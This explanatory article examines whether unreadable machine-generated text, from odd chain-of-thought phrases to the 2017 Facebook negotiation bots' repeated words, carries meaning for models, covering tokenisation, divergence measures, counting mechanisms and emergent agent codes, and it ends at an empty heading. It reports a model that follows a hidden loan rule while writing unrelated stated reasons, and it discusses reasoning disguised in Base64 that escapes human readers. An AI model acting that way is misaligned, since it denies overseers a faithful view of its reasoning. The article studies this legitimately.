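# How unreadable machine-generated text can carry meaning for the model that wrote it

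## What a token sequence is and what it can mean to a model

Large language models are programs that write text by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next. They learn to do this mainly from text that people wrote, so most of their output reads like something a person might have written. But models have also produced long runs of one repeated word, notation that nobody taught them, and sentences made of familiar words that make no sense as a whole. Researchers have also found scrambled strings that steer a model about as well as a plain request does. These are all unreadable sequences, meaning strings that a competent human reader cannot make sense of without help. Whether such a string means anything to the model that wrote it, or to another model that takes it as input, depends on what models do with text in general.

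### From text to tokens

A model receives text as a sequence of tokens, each of them a word, part of a word or a symbol from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the text into these tokens. Many tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which the University of Washington's lecture slides *Tokenization* explain step by step. The procedure starts from single characters, counts how often each pair of neighbours occurs in a large body of text, and joins the most frequent pair into a new token. It repeats the counting and joining until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. Given only the text "low low lower lowest", it might join "l" and "o", then "lo" and "w", then "low" and "e". If it stopped there, "lower" would be split into "lowe" and "r" rather than the meaningful parts "low" and "er", because the procedure joins pairs only by frequency.

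Real vocabularies are large. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 201,088 tokens for the company's two open models, and *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) reports that the vocabulary of the Qwen models grew from 151,936 to 248,320 tokens between 2023 and 2026. Common words get their own token, and rarer words are split into several. *Tokenizers*, a university course text, gives the example of "unforeseen", which splits into "un", "fore" and "seen". The same text also requires that every possible string can be converted into a sequence of tokens, so the tokeniser doesn't reject any string as malformed. Random keystrokes reach the model as a list of token numbers, just as a sentence does.

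### From tokens to the next token

Each token number selects a vector, a list of numbers that the model learned in training. In gpt-oss-120b, the vector is 2,880 numbers long and passes through 36 layers of computation, according to *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026). Within the layers, a mechanism called attention lets each position use the vectors at earlier positions. The numbers that the network computes while processing a token are called activations. They change with the input, while the weights, which are set in training, stay fixed when the model is in use.

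From the vector at the last position the model computes a score *u* for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example of this using the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The software then picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so the model's output becomes part of its next input.

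Each step of that loop adds one token, and a choice among 201,088 tokens can carry at most about 17.6 bits. By contrast, a single pass through a model comprises billions of computations and thousands of internal vectors, as Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) point out in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. Later steps can use the activations at earlier positions through attention, but the weights and the tokens up to that point determine those activations. The weights and the token sequence therefore determine everything the next step has to work with.

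A chain of thought is the text a model writes to itself while working towards an answer. It uses this loop to make intermediate results available to later steps. Developers shape such text mainly through reinforcement learning, which is training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) observe in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that the reward goes largely to a correct final answer. Unless developers add another pressure, the text before the answer can take any form that does not make the answer wrong.

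### Whether people can read it, and whether it is ordinary language

Calling a text gibberish conflates whether a person can follow it, whether it resembles the language people normally write, and whether its content makes any difference to the model that reads it. A text can fail any one of these tests without failing the others.

Legibility is how easily a person can follow a text. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) grade it from 0, totally unintelligible, to 4, easy to follow throughout. They require the text to be in the language of the question, so flawless Chinese reasoning in reply to an English question scores 0. They separately grade coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning the answer needs. A completely illegible text can still earn full marks for coverage if an expert who decodes it finds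 every step. When they disguised good reasoning, the legibility score fell to half of the maximum or less. One disguise was Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, and anyone with a decoder can recover the original in full.

Roytburg and colleagues use "legible" differently. They give a weaker model the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning and measure how often the weaker model then reaches the right answer. Gpt-oss-120b scored 99.7% for legibility with Emmons and colleagues but came eleventh of twelve on the main measure of Roytburg and colleagues. The two teams used different sets of problems, so their results are only loosely comparable, but the difference is still a good reason to use "legible" only for human readers and to treat what a second model can extract separately.

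Perplexity is the usual measure of how ordinary a text is, based on how unlikely the text is, per token, under a model. For a text of *n* tokens, Jurafsky and Martin define it as the probability of the whole text raised to the power −1/*n*. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the whole text has probability 1/64 and perplexity 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Perplexity depends on how the tokeniser cuts the text, so it is hard to compare between models with different tokenisers. It also depends on which model is used to calculate it. Text that a model has just sampled tends to have low perplexity under that same model, however strange it looks, so measuring its distance from human usage takes a second model that learned from human text. A text with low perplexity can still be illegible. For example, a word repeated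 fifty times soon becomes easy to predict, but a person gets nothing from it.

### Functional meaning and how to measure it

The functional meaning of a sequence is the difference its content makes to what its reader then does or predicts. A model responds to any input with a set of probabilities over what comes next, so this kind of meaning can be measured. *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models* (2023) represents the meaning of a sentence, for a given model, as the distribution of continuations that the model assigns to it. Two inputs then have the same functional meaning for that model to the extent that their distributions agree.

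The standard gauge of agreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the formula for two distributions P and Q over the same set of outcomes:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose a model that is asked plainly for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.9 and anything else with probability 0.1. Given an unreadable string instead, the same model answers "Paris" with probability 0.8, and given a random string, with probability 0.1.

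| Input | "Paris" | Anything else | KL divergence from the plain question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Unreadable string | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.037 nats |
| Random string | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.76 nats |

For the unreadable string, the sum is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.037. For the random string, it is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.758. By this measure, the unreadable string has nearly the same effect on the model as the question.

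The table includes the random string as a control. A model might answer "Paris" to almost anything, perhaps because earlier text had already raised the subject of France, and then a small divergence from the plain question would show nothing about the unreadable string. Here the random string produces a very different result, so the small divergence can be credited to the unreadable string's content. A large divergence would show that a string does not mean *that question*, but the string might still mean something else and reliably lead the model to answer "Lyon". The table would not show this because it groups every other answer together, which can only make a divergence look smaller than it is.

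Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, apply the same measure to whole replies. They sample replies to a readable prompt, compute each reply's probability under the model after that prompt and after a second prompt, and average the difference between the logarithms. The averages are much higher than in the one-word example because small differences add up over the tokens of a long reply. Using this measure, they found garbled "twin prompts" that affect a model much like readable ones. A low average applies only to the model tested, so judging a string's effect on another model requires comparing that model's own distributions.

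### Message, filler or by-product

Odd text in the middle of a model's work may be a message, filler or a by-product of training. A message carries a quantity, an instruction or an intermediate result that its reader uses. Some have suggested that the repeated words two Facebook negotiation programs exchanged in 2017 were messages of this kind. Filler gives the model more steps of computation before it has to answer, and other words would serve as well. A by-product has no function and persists because nothing removed it.

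Filler can help newer models answer correctly, although *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from it. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answer competition mathematics problems immediately, with no written reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when a counting sequence came before the answer. Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models and found gains of up to 13 percentage points. They used the same filler sequence for every question, so it could not have held information about any particular one. The choice of filler still mattered. With Qwen3-235B, random numbers and the digits of pi lowered accuracy on multiplication when the prompt contained no worked examples and raised it when there were ten. Baherwani and colleagues do not attribute the effects to extra computation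 alone, because inserted tokens also shift positions and attention. Text that contains no information about a problem can evidently still affect how well a model solves it, so the distinction between filler and message is less clear than the definitions suggest.

The argument that unreadable text is a by-product of training rests on how crude reinforcement learning is. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* describes it as sampling some attempts, scoring them, and making everything in the high-scoring ones more likely, including words that didn't contribute to the score. Its main example is a model that learned to approve or refuse loans by a hidden rule, such as favouring Canadian applicants, while writing readable but irrelevant reasons. The model followed the rule 99.5% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning, and 73.6% or 81.3% of the time, depending on the instructions, when it had to answer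 immediately. The post attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. That may be right, but the experiment cannot rule out that writing the reasons helped the model follow the rule.

*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2025), divides the explanations more finely, listing six possible causes of odd reasoning text. They include a new and more efficient language, accidental habits, and a "context refresh" in which a burst of nonsense helps the model get unstuck. Deleting the odd words should hurt performance a great deal if they are an efficient language, somewhat if they refresh the context, and little or not at all if they are an accident. 1a3orn also expects mixtures of these causes, such as an accidental habit that later becomes useful.

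None of these differences need be visible in the text. A row of dots looks the same whatever the model computes while processing it. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), researchers transplanted the internal values that two open models had stored at filler positions from one problem into another, and the answers switched accordingly. Tokens that all look like blank markers to a person can also have different functions. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes "pause" tokens, which only give a model more time to compute, and "gist" tokens, which training has turned into summaries of a longer text. Readable text is no safer a guide to what the model is computing. A laboratory cited in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) replaced a model's correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text and saw no loss of performance on a formal task.

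Experienced readers of the same transcripts disagree for this reason. In the discussion under *The Unintelligibility is Ours*, a post about odd reasoning text, commenters disagree about phrases like "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from OpenAI's o3 model. One attributes them to language drift, the gradual move away from human usage when nothing rewards staying close to it. Another compares reasoning from before o3's safety training to private notes, written in a shorthand that evolved over time. A third thinks the repetitions are a defect that better training would have avoided. The discussion moved forward on evidence that transcripts from before the safety training largely lacked the repetitive loops, which suggested that the later training had introduced them. Readers could not have learned this from the finished model's output alone.

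## Repeated words as numbers: the 2017 negotiation bots

In June 2017 Facebook's AI laboratory published research on bots that negotiate with each other and with people. A few days later *The Atlantic* printed a conversation between two of them. One kept writing that balls "have zero to me to me to me", repeating "to me" to the end of the line. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, then explained in an interview that agents can invent codes in which saying a word five times means wanting five of something. If the bots were doing this, their repeated words were a fairly simple message. The number of repeats would have to match some quantity in the negotiation, and the network would have to be able to distinguish seven repeats from eight.

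### Dividing books, hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) gave two agents the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls to divide between them. Each agent had its own values for the items and could not see the other's. The whole pool was worth 10 points to each agent. Every item had value for at least one agent and some had value for both, so they could not both score 10. The agents took turns writing messages until one marked the deal as done, and then each separately stated who got what. If their statements conflicted, both scored zero. After ten turns they could also give up, and both would score zero.

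To get examples, the team paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to play the same game with each other. This produced 5,808 dialogues. The players wrote 7.6 words per turn on average and agreed on a deal about 80% of the time. Their average score was 6.0.

The agents were recurrent neural networks, which read text one token at a time (here, a whole word or punctuation mark) and store what they retain in a fixed-length list of numbers called the state. Lewis and colleagues used a type called the gated recurrent unit (GRU). One GRU read the agent's goals as six integers, which gave the number of items of each type and what each was worth. Another read and wrote the dialogue, with a state of 128 numbers. After the dialogue ended, two more GRUs read through it, one forwards and one backwards, and an attention mechanism combined their states to predict the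 final deal. The network used the same weights to read the dialogue as to write it, so any training that changed how an agent wrote also changed how it read.

The agents first learned to predict the human dialogues word by word. This made them fluent but too ready to compromise, so the team had them practise against a partner and rewarded them for their scores. At the end of a practice dialogue of T tokens, the agent's token at position t earned a credit of

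γ^(T−t) × (r − μ)

where r is the agent's final score, μ is the running average of scores so far, and γ is 0.95. If the agent scored 8 when the average was 5, its last token earned a credit of 3, and a token twenty places earlier earned about 1.1. Positive credit made a token more likely in similar circumstances, and the formula takes no account of whether the tokens form English.

When Lewis and colleagues updated both agents in this way, the agents' language moved away from human usage. They mention this only briefly and give no example. Facebook wrote in its post about the research that the agents "developed their own language for negotiating". To prevent this, the team updated only one agent and kept its partner fixed as a model trained to imitate people, so the learner gained nothing from wording the partner could not use. They also followed every four reinforcement learning updates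 with one update on the human dialogues.

The safeguards largely worked. The model's perplexity on human messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86, and the agents still learned to bargain harder. The team also tried a form of look-ahead, in which the agent produced ten candidates for each message, simulated five continuations of the dialogue for each candidate, and sent the one with the best expected score.

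| Method | Score against the imitation model | Score against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Look-ahead | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

These averages count a failed negotiation as zero. The toughest agents did best against the imitation model, but people often walked away from them, and Lewis and colleagues note that these agents tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. All of these agents wrote English, so their scores don't show how well the odd language worked.

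### The shutdown story

The printed conversation comes from Adrienne LaFrance's article for *The Atlantic*, which also appeared as Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017). In mid-July *Fast Company*'s design site ran the interview with Batra. Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand* (2017) repeated the design site's line that the researchers noticed the new language and "Then they stopped it." By 28 July, IFLScience's *Facebook AIs Develop Their Own Language That No Human Can Understand* (2017) was reporting that the bots had performed so well that somebody shut them down. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, describes how the story grew into one about an emergency shutdown, although the researchers had only reprogrammed the system.

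Facebook did stop some experiments, because it wanted bots that could talk to people. Mike Lewis, the paper's lead author, told Snopes that there was no panic and that nobody had shut the project down. In some early experiments the team rewarded only success at the task, and the bots stopped using English words as people do, so the team switched to established methods for keeping them to English. The June paper supports this account, since it described the fixed partner weeks before the shutdown headlines. In a post that Business Standard reported, Batra also objected that changing the parameters of an experiment is not "shutting down AI".

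Lewis also told Snopes that "in some sense" the bots had a simple language. Lewis had worked on the experiments, so this judgement counts for something, but the team published no test of whether one bot's odd wording changed what the other did.

### Batra's example and the actual transcript

Several reports of the *Fast Company* interview repeat Batra's remark, including Big Think's *Facebook Catches Two Chatbots Speaking Their Own Language*. Batra said that agents drift away from understandable language and invent codewords. In Batra's example, "if I say 'the' five times", the listener takes this to mean five copies of an item. Batra compared this to the shorthand that communities of people create. The example illustrates the kind of code that agents can arrive at, but it is not a translation of the printed conversation, in which the word "the" never occurs.

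The transcript does not look efficient, although the same article, as Snopes quotes it, credited the software with learning to negotiate with more "speed and efficiency" than people. It has twelve lines, six each from bots called Alice and Bob. Alice's lines are 18 or 20 words long, while the average human turn is 7.6 words. If each word and full stop counts as one token, the lines break down as follows.

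| Bot | Start of the line | Rest of the line | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, four lines | "balls have zero" or "balls have 0" | "to me" eight times, then a lone "to" | 20 |
| Alice, two lines | "balls have a ball" | "to me" seven times | 18 |
| Bob, two lines | "you" or "can", three "i"s, "everything else" | 14 full stops | 20 |
| Bob, two lines | "you" or "can", five "i"s, "everything else" | 14 full stops | 22 |
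| Bob, one line | "you", one "i", "everything else" | 14 full stops | 18 |
| Bob, one line | one "i" | 19 full stops | 20 |

Alice's repeated "to me" makes little sense as a number. Her lines with "zero" repeat it eight times, while those with "a ball" repeat it seven times. Eight is also more than the entire pool in the published task, which never had more than seven items in total. The opening words fully determine the number of repeats, so Bob could not learn anything more from the count. Four of Alice's six lines break off after "to", which suggests that they ran out of room.

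A limit of exactly twenty tokens does not fit all the lines, though. It would have allowed an eighth "to me" after "balls have a ball", and two of Bob's lines are longer than twenty tokens. Bob's full stops do not pad each line to a fixed length either, since there are 14 of them whether the opening has four, six or eight words. The lines average just under twenty tokens, but twelve lines are too few to show what rule, if any, produced that length.

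Bob's "i" is a better candidate for a number. It occurs three, one, five, one, five and three times in the six lines, all possible quantities in a pool of five to seven items. But Alice's replies don't vary consistently with the count. After the two lines with one "i", Alice answered once with "a ball" and once with "zero", and the same happened after the two lines with five. This doesn't rule out a code, because Alice's replies could also have depended on the earlier conversation. Testing the idea further would require the pool, both sets of values and the final deal, none of which appeared with the transcript.

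A Facebook spokesperson told LaFrance that conversations like this sometimes still ended in successful negotiations. This is weak evidence that the messages carried meaning, because agents can also agree without exchanging information. In Facebook's example, a pool of two books, one hat and three balls can be divided in 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 ways, so two agents choosing at random would agree about 4% of the time. Two agents trained together could do much better by learning a fixed way to divide each pool. The spokesperson gave no success rate for these negotiations, or for the same agents with their messages scrambled.

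In Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*, Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, likens the transcript to what Google Translate then produced from certain nonsensical inputs. He links to earlier posts with titles such as "The sphere of the sphere is the sphere of the sphere". Nobody takes those repetitions for numbers. Like the bots, Google's translator was a recurrent network that wrote one word at a time. Such a network can get stuck in a loop when writing a phrase returns it to nearly the same state as before, so it writes the phrase again. Liberman allows that people might reasonably call the bots' system a language, as they do with machine language, but he doubts that it has the structure of a human one and thinks there is too little information to tell.

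Lewis and colleagues doubled the scores that go into the softmax, which makes likely words even likelier and would have made the bots' loops longer. If the network gives "to" a probability of 0.9 after "me" and the end of the turn 0.1, doubling the scores squares both probabilities, and after rescaling they are 0.988 and 0.012. The loop then lasts about 80 rounds on average instead of 10, unless something cuts it off. Lewis and colleagues report this setting for their main experiments, but the runs behind the transcript may have used another.

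A loop is therefore the better explanation of "to me", but the "i"s remain unexplained. Facebook released its code and data, so someone could test whether the number of repeats matters. They could train both agents without the safeguards, then change only the number of repeats in a message and see whether the partner's final division changes.

### How a recurrent network can count

Such an experiment could succeed only if the partner's network can track the number of repeats. A recurrent network can do this in principle. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) explains that it can update a counter in its state with every token it reads, much as a person counts step by step. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) examines how far the counter can go, which depends on the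 type of network.

They compare the GRU with the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. For a single number c in its memory, an LSTM computes

c(new) = f × c(old) + i × p

where f and i are "gates" between 0 and 1, and p is a proposed value between −1 and 1. If the network sets f, i and p all to 1 whenever it reads a certain word, c goes up by one each time and has no fixed ceiling. A GRU has only one gate, z, in the corresponding step:

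h(new) = z × h(old) + (1 − z) × p

The new value is a weighted average of the old value and the proposal, so it always stays between −1 and 1. A GRU therefore has to represent its whole count within that range.

Weiss and colleagues mention that one way to do this is to shrink a number by a constant factor with every repeat. If the number starts at 1 and each repeat multiplies it by 0.9, it is 0.590 after five repeats and 0.531 after six, a difference of 0.059. After 50 and 51 repeats it is 0.00515 and 0.00464, a difference of about 0.0005. Smaller, more even steps would help with larger counts, but the network would have to hold its gate at a precise intermediate value, which is hard to learn and easily disturbed. They conclude that, in practice, a GRU can learn to count up to some limit it has met in training but does poorly far beyond it. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves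 that a GRU with finite precision is exactly as powerful as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states, which must eventually confuse some counts.

Weiss and colleagues also trained small networks of both types, with ten numbers in the state, to recognise strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. The training strings had up to 100 of each letter. The LSTM worked well up to 256, and plots of its memory showed numbers that rose with each a and fell with each b. The GRU made mistakes even within its training range, accepting strings with one b too many once there were more than 38 a's. On a harder version with three letters, it wrongly accepted a string of nine a's, ten b's and twelve c's. In random tests, the LSTM was right 100% of the time on the two-letter task and 98.6% on the three-letter task, while the GRU was right 87.0% and 86.9% of the time.

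The dialogue GRU in Facebook's agents had 128 numbers in its state, and the quantities in the game went no higher than seven, so it could probably count that far. The agents would still have had to learn to express quantities by repeating words, because people dividing up hats and balls do not normally do this. Lewis told Snopes that the bots' odd usage appeared after thousands of conversations, which may or may not have been enough practice to learn such a code.

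### How attention can count

Facebook's agents also used attention when they worked out the final deal, and later language models use it throughout. Attention takes a weighted average of the vectors at different positions. The weights come from a softmax, so they always add up to 1, which tends to hide the number of tokens. If *n* identical tokens have equal scores, each gets a weight of 1/*n*, and averaging *n* copies of a vector gives the same vector whether *n* is 5 or 50.

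One different token is enough to make the count visible. This "anchor" might be the marker at the start of a message. If it has the same score *s* as each of the *n* repeats, its weight is

w = eˢ / (eˢ + n × eˢ) = 1 / (1 + n)

Suppose the anchor's vector has a 1 in some position where the repeated token's vector has a 0. The average then has exactly *w* in that position, and later parts of the network can recover the count as 1/*w* − 1. Higher counts are harder to tell apart, because one more repeat changes *w* by only 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)), which shrinks roughly as 1/*n*².

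| Repeats | Weight on the anchor | Change with one more repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.0076 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.0004 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

Going from five repeats to six changes the anchor's weight about 63 times as much as going from 50 to 51, so large counts are much harder to tell apart than small ones. A network can shift the range in which it counts well by giving the anchor a higher score. If the anchor weighs as much as 50 repeats, its weight after *n* repeats is 50/(50 + *n*). The step from 50 to 51 then grows about 13-fold, to 0.005, while the step from five to six shrinks to 0.016.

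The network also has to turn 1/(1 + *n*) back into *n*. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) prove that the part of the layer that does this must grow in proportion to the longest count it should handle, so a model of fixed size cannot use this method on arbitrarily long texts. They also describe a method in which the model keeps a separate running total for every token in the vocabulary, but this needs vectors at least as long as the vocabulary. When they tested Google's Gemini and Gemma models, the models counted well in texts made of only two different tokens and less well as the number of different tokens grew. A line such as Alice's has only a handful of different words, so it is closer to the easy two-token case.

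Rounding also limits how many repeats a model can tell apart. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) considers two inputs that are identical except that one repeats its last token once more. It proves that a transformer's final vectors for the two become arbitrarily close as the inputs get longer, provided that the effect of a token's position fades with distance. Computers store the vectors with limited precision, so at some length the difference disappears. Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. In that format, the weight 1/(1 + *n*) starts to round to the same value for neighbouring counts at around 180 repeats. When Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 to add up or count long rows of ones, its most common answer was 100, which looks more like a guess at a familiar number than a count.

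### Counting in current language models

Models have improved since then, but they still fail to count exactly at modest lengths. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models rows of identical items and recorded the longest row each could usually count exactly. The median limit was 50 items. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 317, and the best model reached 627. In the 77 models tested both with and without written reasoning, the median change in the limit was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan suggest the median didn't improve because the items are identical, so a model cannot match a note such as "40 so far" to a place in the row.

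These results agree with the attention argument in that the models struggle only with large counts. *The Position Curse* (2026) likewise reports that Qwen3.5 models with nine billion parameters or more counted sequences of up to 20 items almost perfectly, while the two-billion-parameter version managed 78%. But the failures don't look like the effect of a gradually fading signal. Dai and Fan found that accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% within a stretch only a tenth as long as the limit. Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash was often wrong by exactly 100 (32 of 47 errors in one test), which left the last digit correct, whereas a fading signal would lose that digit first. The model reasons before it answers, so it may have dropped the hundred in its written reasoning, which Dai and Fan could not rule out.

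The choice of repeated token and separator also matters more than the formula suggests. One model counted the letter "a" up to 89 when the separator was a comma, but only up to 19 when it was a section sign (§). *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports similar effects at much smaller counts. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, answered "8" when asked how often a word occurred in a row of ten, whether the word was "apple", "cat" or "the", the word in Batra's example. It answered correctly for ten repeats of the digit 1 or 0. The larger Llama-3.2-3B answered "14" for ten repeats of "apple" separated by spaces and "10" when they were separated by commas.

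At ten repeats the attention weights are still far apart, so Venkatesh looked for the cause elsewhere in the network. A linear probe, a simple formula fitted to a model's activations, recovered the correct count almost perfectly from the first layer onward. A late block of Llama-3.2-1B then overwrote whatever had been there with "8". Disabling that block sometimes changed the wrong answer but never produced the right one. The probe may have been detecting prompt length, which rises with the count in these tests, though a reader of a repetition code could use either.

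*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap between activations and answers in seven larger models, using lists of 3 to 15 items. When a model answered wrongly, a probe could still recover the true count from its activations 85% to 96% of the time. The mistakes differed from model to model. Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters was always right in one set of ten-item lists but got only 5% right with eleven items, because it tends to replace odd numbers with nearby even ones. Llama 3.1 usually answered too low. Two models can therefore give different counts for the same row of repeated words, so a repetition code that works between copies of one model might fail with another.

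Finding a count in a model's activations also does not show that the model uses it. Dai and Fan fitted a linear readout of the count in six open models, then altered that quantity at the last token before the answer, and the answers almost never changed. When they altered it at the positions of the counted items, about halfway through the network, the answers changed in three of the six models.

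## How agents trained together develop a private code

Two agents can use repeated words as numbers only if the reader interprets them as the writer intends. The usual model of how such a convention arises is the signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis described in *Convention* (1969).

### The signalling game

One player, the sender, observes which of several states the world is in and sends a signal. The other player, the receiver, sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. Each state has one act that fits it, and both players earn the same payoff if the receiver picks that act. The signals have no meaning at the start.

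Suppose the sender wants one, two or three balls, each equally often, and can send "hat", "book" or "ball". It sends "hat" for one, "book" for two and "ball" for three, and the receiver reads the words the same way. The pair always succeeds, and a player who changed the code alone would only cause mistakes, so game theorists call this an equilibrium. The same is true of every code that gives each quantity its own word, if the receiver decodes it correctly. Three words allow six such codes. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 1,000 × 999 × 998, or nearly a billion, and only one of them is "one", "two", "three". All of these codes earn the full reward, so rewarding only success does not favour the human words.

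Some equilibria are worse. If the sender always sends "hat" and the receiver always hands over one ball, they succeed a third of the time, and neither can do better by changing alone. If two quantities share a word, they succeed two thirds of the time, and this can also be stable. Success above chance is good evidence that the signals carry information, because the receiver has no other way to learn the right quantity.

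The repetition code that Dhruv Batra described is another equilibrium. Sending "the" once, twice or three times takes (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2 tokens on average, while three different words take one token each. If success gives a reward of 1 and each token carries a penalty of *c*, the average reward is 1 − 2*c* for the repetition code and 1 − *c* for the distinct words. With no penalty, both codes get 1, so the reward favors neither. With a penalty of 0.1 per token, the repetition code gets 0.8 and the distinct words get 0.9.

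A pair that already uses repetition may still not switch to a shorter code. A sender that replaced "the the the" with a new word would use two fewer tokens and avoid a penalty of 0.2, but it would lose a reward of 1 because its partner would not have learned the word. So repetition remains an equilibrium as long as the penalty per token is below 0.5. The two agents would have to change together, or find the shorter code before they settled on the longer one.

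### Codes that work but do not resemble language

Batra also co-wrote *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017), which examined when invented codes start to resemble human language. The researchers trained two small recurrent networks to play a question-and-answer game. A-BOT received an object's colour, shape and style, each with four possible values, giving 64 possible objects. Q-BOT received no information about the object, only which two of the three attributes it had to report. Each agent sent one token in each of two rounds, and then Q-BOT answered. Both agents gained 1 point for a correct answer and lost 10 for a wrong one.

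Kottur and colleagues tested whether the code was compositional, meaning that its parts have their own meanings and combine to describe new things. For example, a person who knows "red" and "square" can describe a red square without having seen one. The team trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest.

The agents always reached 100% accuracy on the training objects, but how they did so depended on the restrictions. When each agent had 64 tokens, A-BOT mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair of tokens that identified the whole object. Both "14, 31" and "40, 1" stood for a filled red triangle. This code had no entries for new objects, and Q-BOT got both attributes right for only 25.6% of them.

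The team then cut the vocabularies to three tokens for Q-BOT, enough for one per attribute, and twelve for A-BOT, enough for one per value. But Q-BOT conveyed the whole task with its first token, and A-BOT spread its answer over two tokens that meant nothing separately. The agents did better on new objects than before, but still poorly.

A compositional code appeared only when A-BOT's vocabulary was cut to four tokens and its memory was erased between rounds. A-BOT could no longer tell the rounds apart, so its tokens had to mean the same thing in both. Q-BOT used "Y" to ask for the shape and "X" to ask for the colour, and A-BOT answered "2" for square and "4" for red. Accuracy on new objects rose to 74.4%. The agents scored perfectly on the training objects in all three cases, so nobody could have told from that score which kind of code they were using.

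Agents' messages can also be far longer than necessary. In human languages, frequent words tend to be short, which is called Zipf's law of abbreviation. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, tested whether this pattern would appear between two LSTM networks. The speaker received one of 1,000 arbitrary items and sent up to 30 symbols, including an end marker, and the listener had to name the item. The most frequent item made up 13% of the inputs and appeared 1,000 times as often as the rarest.

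Agents that learned the task, with accuracy above 99%, sent messages that were nearly all close to the maximum length. They used the longest messages for the most frequent items, whereas people tend to use shorter words for things they mention often. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, the average message lengths, weighted by how often each item occurred, were:

| Code | Average length |
|---|---|
| Shortest possible code | 2.29 |
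| Arabic words | 3.14 |
| English words | 3.68 |
| Agents with a cost on length | 7.22 |
| Random typing | 21.30 |
| Agents with no cost on length | 29.40 |

To find out why trained agents used long messages, Chaabouni and colleagues looked at networks before any training. Untrained speakers did not favour long messages and behaved like random typists. But untrained listeners ended up in more widely separated internal states after reading the trained agents' long messages than after reading random, optimal or human ones. Long messages were therefore easier for the listener to tell apart, and the speaker was not penalized for sending them.

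When the team added a penalty for each symbol, frequent items got shorter messages, as in human language. But fewer pairs of agents learned to communicate as the penalty rose. In a version with 1,000 symbols, no pair succeeded once the penalty exceeded the level that produced nearly optimal message lengths.

The long messages were highly repetitive. With an alphabet of five, the message for the most frequent item began with "3, 4, 4, 4", followed by a long run of 1s and then a run of 4s. These messages worked almost perfectly, but the runs could not represent quantities because the items were arbitrary and had none. Repetition can therefore be part of a working code without representing a number. It may help the listener tell messages apart, although Chaabouni and colleagues did not establish its cause.

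### How agents drift from human language

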